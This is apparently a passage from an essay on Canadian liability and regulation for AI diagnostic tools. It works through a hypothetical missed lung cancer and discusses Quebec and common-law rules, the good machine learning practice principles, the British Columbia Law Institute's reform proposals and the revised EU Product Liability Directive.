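A change plan can shorten that wait without lowering the standard of review, but only if Health Canada examines the protocol as carefully as a new model and can tell when a company has departed from it. An inspector could check the company's records to see whether it ran the tests it promised. But the department would need results from hospitals in Halifax to learn whether the retrained model finds more cancers there, and the surest way to get those results is to make submitting them a condition of the licence.

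## Liability and her proposal for design standards

If a licensed program misses a cancer, Health Canada can add conditions to the licence or suspend it, but the patient has to seek compensation in court, mostly under provincial law. In their 2020 paper, Bourassa Forcier and colleagues argue that this law is enough, in most cases, for developers and users of AI to work out who would be responsible for an injury. They also write that uncertainty about liability makes doctors reluctant to use the technology. The rules may be adequate and still leave doctors uncertain if courts have hardly ever applied them to AI. In *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022), Jassar, Adams and colleagues still found little Canadian precedent.

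Quebec has a civil code for private law, while the other provinces use common law, which judges develop case by case. The 2020 paper covers both systems, using fictional patients.

### Ms. Lafrance and her doctor

Ms. Lafrance is seventy and has a bad cough. A CT scan shows a four-millimetre nodule in her left lung. In this hypothetical case, accepted practice for a nodule under five millimetres is to repeat the scan every three months until the nodule reaches ten millimetres. Her physician, Dr. Knapp, wants to control costs, so he relies on a new AI tool that looks for genetic mutations linked to malignant tumours. He then tells her she does not have cancer. Six months later the nodule measures fifteen millimetres, a biopsy shows that it is malignant, and her prognosis is bleak.

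In a common-law province, the patient would sue Dr. Knapp for negligence. In Quebec, she would typically claim that he broke a contractual duty to use reasonable means. The test is much the same, because in both systems she must show that he fell short of what a reasonable doctor would have done. Bourassa Forcier and her co-authors think the patient has an arguable case, since he let the tool replace the follow-up scans when he could have treated its result like a colleague's advice. They compare him to a pharmacist who relies on software to flag incompatible drugs and does not read a patient's file. Quebec has long accepted that such a pharmacist can be liable.

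The patient must also prove that the mistake caused her injury. For example, she might have to show that prompt treatment would have given her a better than 50% chance of survival. That can be difficult in cancer cases, because the stage of the disease when the doctor ruled it out may be unknown.

This case favours the paper's thesis because Ms. Lafrance can prove that Dr. Knapp skipped the scans without knowing how the tool works. If he had ordered every scan and the tool had misread them all, she would find it much harder to show that he was careless. In Quebec she would have another argument if the tool had malfunctioned, because a doctor who provides a service with a device owes the same warranties as its seller.

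If AI becomes part of normal practice, a patient could also sue a doctor or hospital for failing to use it. The authors add that a hospital's liability would probably be limited if it could not afford the technology.

### Why a known error rate is not a defect

Ms. Lafrance has a weaker claim against the company that made the tool. Every diagnostic tool is sometimes wrong, and Bourassa Forcier and colleagues do not regard a mistake within the tool's known limits as a defect. Ms. Lafrance would need to show, for example, that a malfunction distorted or left out essential data, or that the company failed to warn users about the tool's limits.

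Suppose the tool misses five in every hundred cancers and the company tells doctors so. Ms. Lafrance's cancer may simply be one of the five. But if the tool misses twenty in every hundred cancers in women over seventy, and the company never checked or never told anyone, she has a much better case.

In a common-law province she would have to prove that the company was negligent. In Quebec, which has strict liability, she would only have to prove that the tool had a safety defect and that the defect caused her injury. Under the Civil Code, a product has a safety defect if it does not offer "the safety which a person is normally entitled to expect". The authors doubt that she would win in either system, because they think people's expectations will take account of the tool's known error rate. But a general warning that the tool may be unreliable would probably not protect the company, because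 the test is what a normal user can reasonably expect. Quebec also restricts waivers of liability for bodily injury.

The thesis is therefore more reassuring for developers than for patients. The law determines who is responsible, but if the doctor was careful and the tool performed as advertised, the patient bears the loss.

If both the doctor and the company are at fault, Ms. Lafrance can sue either or both, and if she sues only one, that defendant can seek contribution from the other. The company might argue that Dr. Knapp's decision to stop the scans broke the chain of causation. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), courts ask whether such an intervening act was foreseeable and whether it was independent of the defendant's conduct. A company that sold its tool as a way to avoid repeat scans would have difficulty using this defence.

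### Unknown defects and later updates

The authors use the example of a home robot that falls on a visitor to explain an important exception to strict liability in Quebec. Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer avoids liability if nobody could have known of the defect, given the state of knowledge when it supplied the product, and if it warned users once the defect became known. The authors think this defence could succeed for deep learning in particular, because the field is advancing so quickly.

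A company cannot raise the defence against a consumer who bought the robot, because Quebec's Consumer Protection Act puts that risk on the business. But it could raise the defence against the visitor and Ms. Lafrance, because neither of them bought anything.

The visitor might also rely on a Quebec rule about dangerous objects. If an object causes harm by its own "autonomous act", the law presumes that its custodian, usually the owner, was at fault. The authors argue that the manufacturer could become the custodian if it kept effective control after delivery, for instance through a contract for maintenance and regular updates, which is how many companies sell software.

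The argument is interesting but limited. The custodian can escape liability by proving that it took reasonable care, and the complexity of AI makes this easier, unless earlier incidents had given warning of the problem. The paper also applies the rule to a robot that physically injures someone, but a wrong result on a screen, which a doctor then acts on, may not count as an autonomous act.

### What the authors propose

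Bourassa Forcier and her colleagues are cautious about new liability schemes. Others had suggested a strict liability regime specifically for AI companies, possibly with compulsory insurance, or a no-fault fund that would pay patients without a lawsuit. She and her colleagues call these ideas appealing but first want to know whether existing rules protect victims well enough without discouraging new technology. They also doubt that a no-fault scheme is politically likely. Quebec had debated one for medical accidents but never adopted it, although the province had narrower schemes for vaccination and tainted blood.

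They think that Quebec has found a good balance, and that common-law provinces might borrow from it or from the European Union (EU) law that inspired it. An Ontario patient would then no longer have to prove negligence, but would still have to prove a defect.

Their other proposal is preventive. Until there is more case law, they suggest considering international guidelines on "Good AI Design/Manufacturing Practice", modelled on the drug manufacturing and clinical trial guidelines of the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry. The suggestion is a single sentence at the end of the paper, which does not specify what the guidelines should contain or whether they should be binding. In Canada, the Food and Drug Regulations require companies to follow good manufacturing practice for drugs and good clinical practice in trials,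 so the chosen models have legal backing.

### The regulators' ten principles

On 27 October 2021, eighteen months after the paper, Health Canada, the FDA and the British regulator, the MHRA, issued *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (MHRA, 2021). Its ten principles resemble the paper's proposal, though there is no evidence that the paper influenced them. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published its own final version, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (IMDRF, 2025), in January 2025. According to Al-Faruque and Mezher's *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (2025), the two sets of principles are practically identical.

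The right-hand column below illustrates how a company might apply each principle to a tool like Dr. Knapp's.

| Principle | Possible application to the lung tool |
|---|---|
| 1. Understand the intended use and involve experts from several fields | Radiologists and engineers decide whether the tool may replace follow-up scans |
| 2. Follow good software, design and security practices | The company can trace which version produced a result |
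| 3. Use data that represent the intended patients | The test scans include women of Ms. Lafrance's age |
| 4. Keep training and test data independent | No patient's scans appear in both sets |
| 5. Choose suitable reference standards | Biopsies confirm which nodules were cancerous |
| 6. Fit the model to the data and the intended use | Developers check that it has not just memorised its training scans |
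| 7. Assess the human and the AI together | A study measures whether doctors rely on the tool too much |
| 8. Test under clinically relevant conditions | The tests include very small nodules |
| 9. Give users clear, essential information | Doctors learn how often the tool misses cancers, and in which patients |
| 10. Monitor the model in use and manage retraining risks | The company checks accuracy after sale and after each retraining |

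The seventh and ninth principles are the most relevant to Ms. Lafrance, whose doctor relied too heavily on the tool and may not have understood its limits. None of the ten deals with compensation. The law firm Smart & Biggar listed accountability for software mistakes among the problems Health Canada still had to address.

The principles do not bind manufacturers. IMDRF describes them as a "call to action" to standards organisations, regulators and other bodies. The three regulators followed them with another set of guiding principles, MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024). IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a more detailed draft released in April, links the principles to stages in a device's life and has appendices on evaluation metrics and labelling. It is closer to the practical guidelines that exist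 for drugs, but it would bind no one unless a national regulator adopted it.

Voluntary principles can still matter in court. The British Columbia Law Institute, a law reform body, urges judges in its *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024) to consider internationally recognised good practice when deciding how careful a developer should have been. If the company had tested its tool on the same patients' scans it used for training, Ms. Lafrance's expert could cite the fourth principle as evidence of negligence. The principle would not settle the case, because courts treat industry practice as relevant but not decisive.

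### Proving a defect in an opaque model

The Law Institute's report is also the most thorough test of the 2020 thesis, at least for common law. Its committee agreed that existing law should be the starting point, but concluded that opaque AI could make fault practically impossible to prove and made nine recommendations for adapting the rules.

Plaintiffs can have difficulty getting information about how a program works. In a Texas case about a school district that had dismissed teachers based on software ratings, the supplier refused to show its algorithms and source code to either side. Before trial, a Canadian plaintiff can question a company's witness about facts, but cannot require an opinion on why the program produced a particular result. Canadian courts used to infer negligence from some accidents that would not ordinarily happen without it. In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada abandoned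 that doctrine as a separate rule and told courts to weigh the circumstantial evidence with the other evidence.

Explanation software may not help much. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, point out that common tools for explaining an opaque model give a plausible account of its output, not the reasoning behind it. Different tools can also explain the same model differently, so each side's expert could present an explanation that suited that side's case.

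The British Columbia Law Institute therefore proposes that a court should be able to infer that a lack of reasonable care caused the harm if three conditions are met:

- The AI system's output caused the harm.
- The evidence shows neither that the people behind the system took reasonable care nor an explanation for its behaviour that is consistent with such care.
- The system's opacity or other features make it unreasonable to expect the plaintiff to identify a particular mistake by a particular defendant.

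A defendant could rebut the inference by proving it had taken reasonable care. In *AI and Civil Liability* (2024), the British Columbia branch of the Canadian Bar Association likewise supports negligence rules but asks courts to consider the power imbalance that plaintiffs face.

Even this reform might not help Ms. Lafrance. The company could say that her result was one of the tool's expected errors, which can occur even when a company takes reasonable care. To answer that, she would need evidence about other patients. If the tool missed far more cancers in practice than the company had stated, she could show that it was defective without explaining how the opaque model works. But her proof may depend on performance data that only the company or the hospitals hold.

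The Law Institute rejects strict liability, whereas Bourassa Forcier and colleagues favour Quebec's version of it. They disagree less than it seems, because the Law Institute has in mind a rule under which the plaintiff proves only damage and causation, while Quebec also requires a defect. One of the Law Institute's objections is that companies would have less reason to improve their standards if they were liable no matter how careful they had been. That is debatable, since a company that pays for every injury still saves money by preventing injuries.

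### The revised European rules

Quebec's strict liability rules are partly based on EU law, which has since changed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect unless the company rebuts the presumption.

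These rules would help Ms. Lafrance obtain the tool's performance data. She would still have to show that a defect was likely, so one missed cancer might not be enough.

Under the directive, a manufacturer also cannot escape liability on the ground that a defect appeared after sale if its own update caused the defect. Bourassa Forcier and colleagues could reach a similar result only by arguing about custody. The directive keeps the development risk defence, although member states may exclude it in some cases.

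In 2020, as Jassar and colleagues describe, the European Parliament recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, a category that included medical devices. The European Commission instead proposed a separate directive to ease the burden of proof in fault-based claims, then withdrew it in 2025. Common-law provinces that follow the 2020 paper's advice to borrow from Quebec or from Europe now have two noticeably different models to choose from.

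### How a device licence affects a lawsuit

A licence from Health Canada does not protect a company from being sued. Courts across Canada, including in Quebec, do not treat regulatory compliance as a bar to liability, according to Torys' *Product liability in Canada* (2019). Osler's *Product Liability Defence North and South of the Border* warns American manufacturers that compliance with the Food and Drugs Act has not historically been a defence in Canada. In the United States, by contrast, federal approval can block some claims under state law.

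Compliance can still help the company. A lawyer interviewed for Lexpert's *Class actions and limited preemption* calls it persuasive evidence that a defendant met the standard of care. An older article, Mondaq's *Regulatory trends in the courts*, suggests that compliance might carry more weight for drugs and devices because they are so strictly regulated, but describes the question as unsettled for drugs.

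The weight a licence deserves should depend on how closely Health Canada reviewed the device. A Class IV licence is better evidence that the manufacturer was careful than a Class II licence, which rests largely on the manufacturer's own word. Any licence is weaker evidence of care for a version the manufacturer released later under a change control plan. In Quebec, the main question in a strict liability claim is whether the product was as safe as people could expect, and a licence does not answer it.

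### Data, explanations and funding

In their 2019 article on data, Bourassa Forcier and colleagues favour broad consent for health research, in which a patient agrees once to a defined framework for future studies and an ethics committee reviews each project. Broad consent could make it easier to gather data that represent the patients a device is meant for, as the third principle requires. They also want Canadian privacy law to require protections from the design stage, and suggest considering stronger powers for the federal Privacy Commissioner, because people who do not trust the system may refuse to share their data.

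The same article predicted that Health Canada would approve devices that profile people automatically if they came with a "white box", meaning a way to understand how the device created the profile. Health Canada has not made this a general condition, and opaque software can still get a licence.

In *Innovations en soins et services à domicile au Québec*, Bourassa Forcier, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) observed that the Quebec government was paying to launch many technology products for older people with no apparent plan for funding them later, though they left these products out of their detailed study. Some pilot projects also depend on temporary exemptions from legislation or collective agreements, and face difficulties when those exemptions end.

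The paper recommends a single public register of home-care innovations. It also recommends that the government settle long-term funding at the start, track and publish the results of the projects it funds, including the failures, and measure quality of care and patient satisfaction as well as costs and patient numbers. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with people who ran the projects and stood to gain from more funding, so it is better evidence of the obstacles they met than of whether every project deserved to continue. That is a good reason to publish the failures too. A hospital considering a diagnostic tool could then find out whether it had already performed badly elsewhere.
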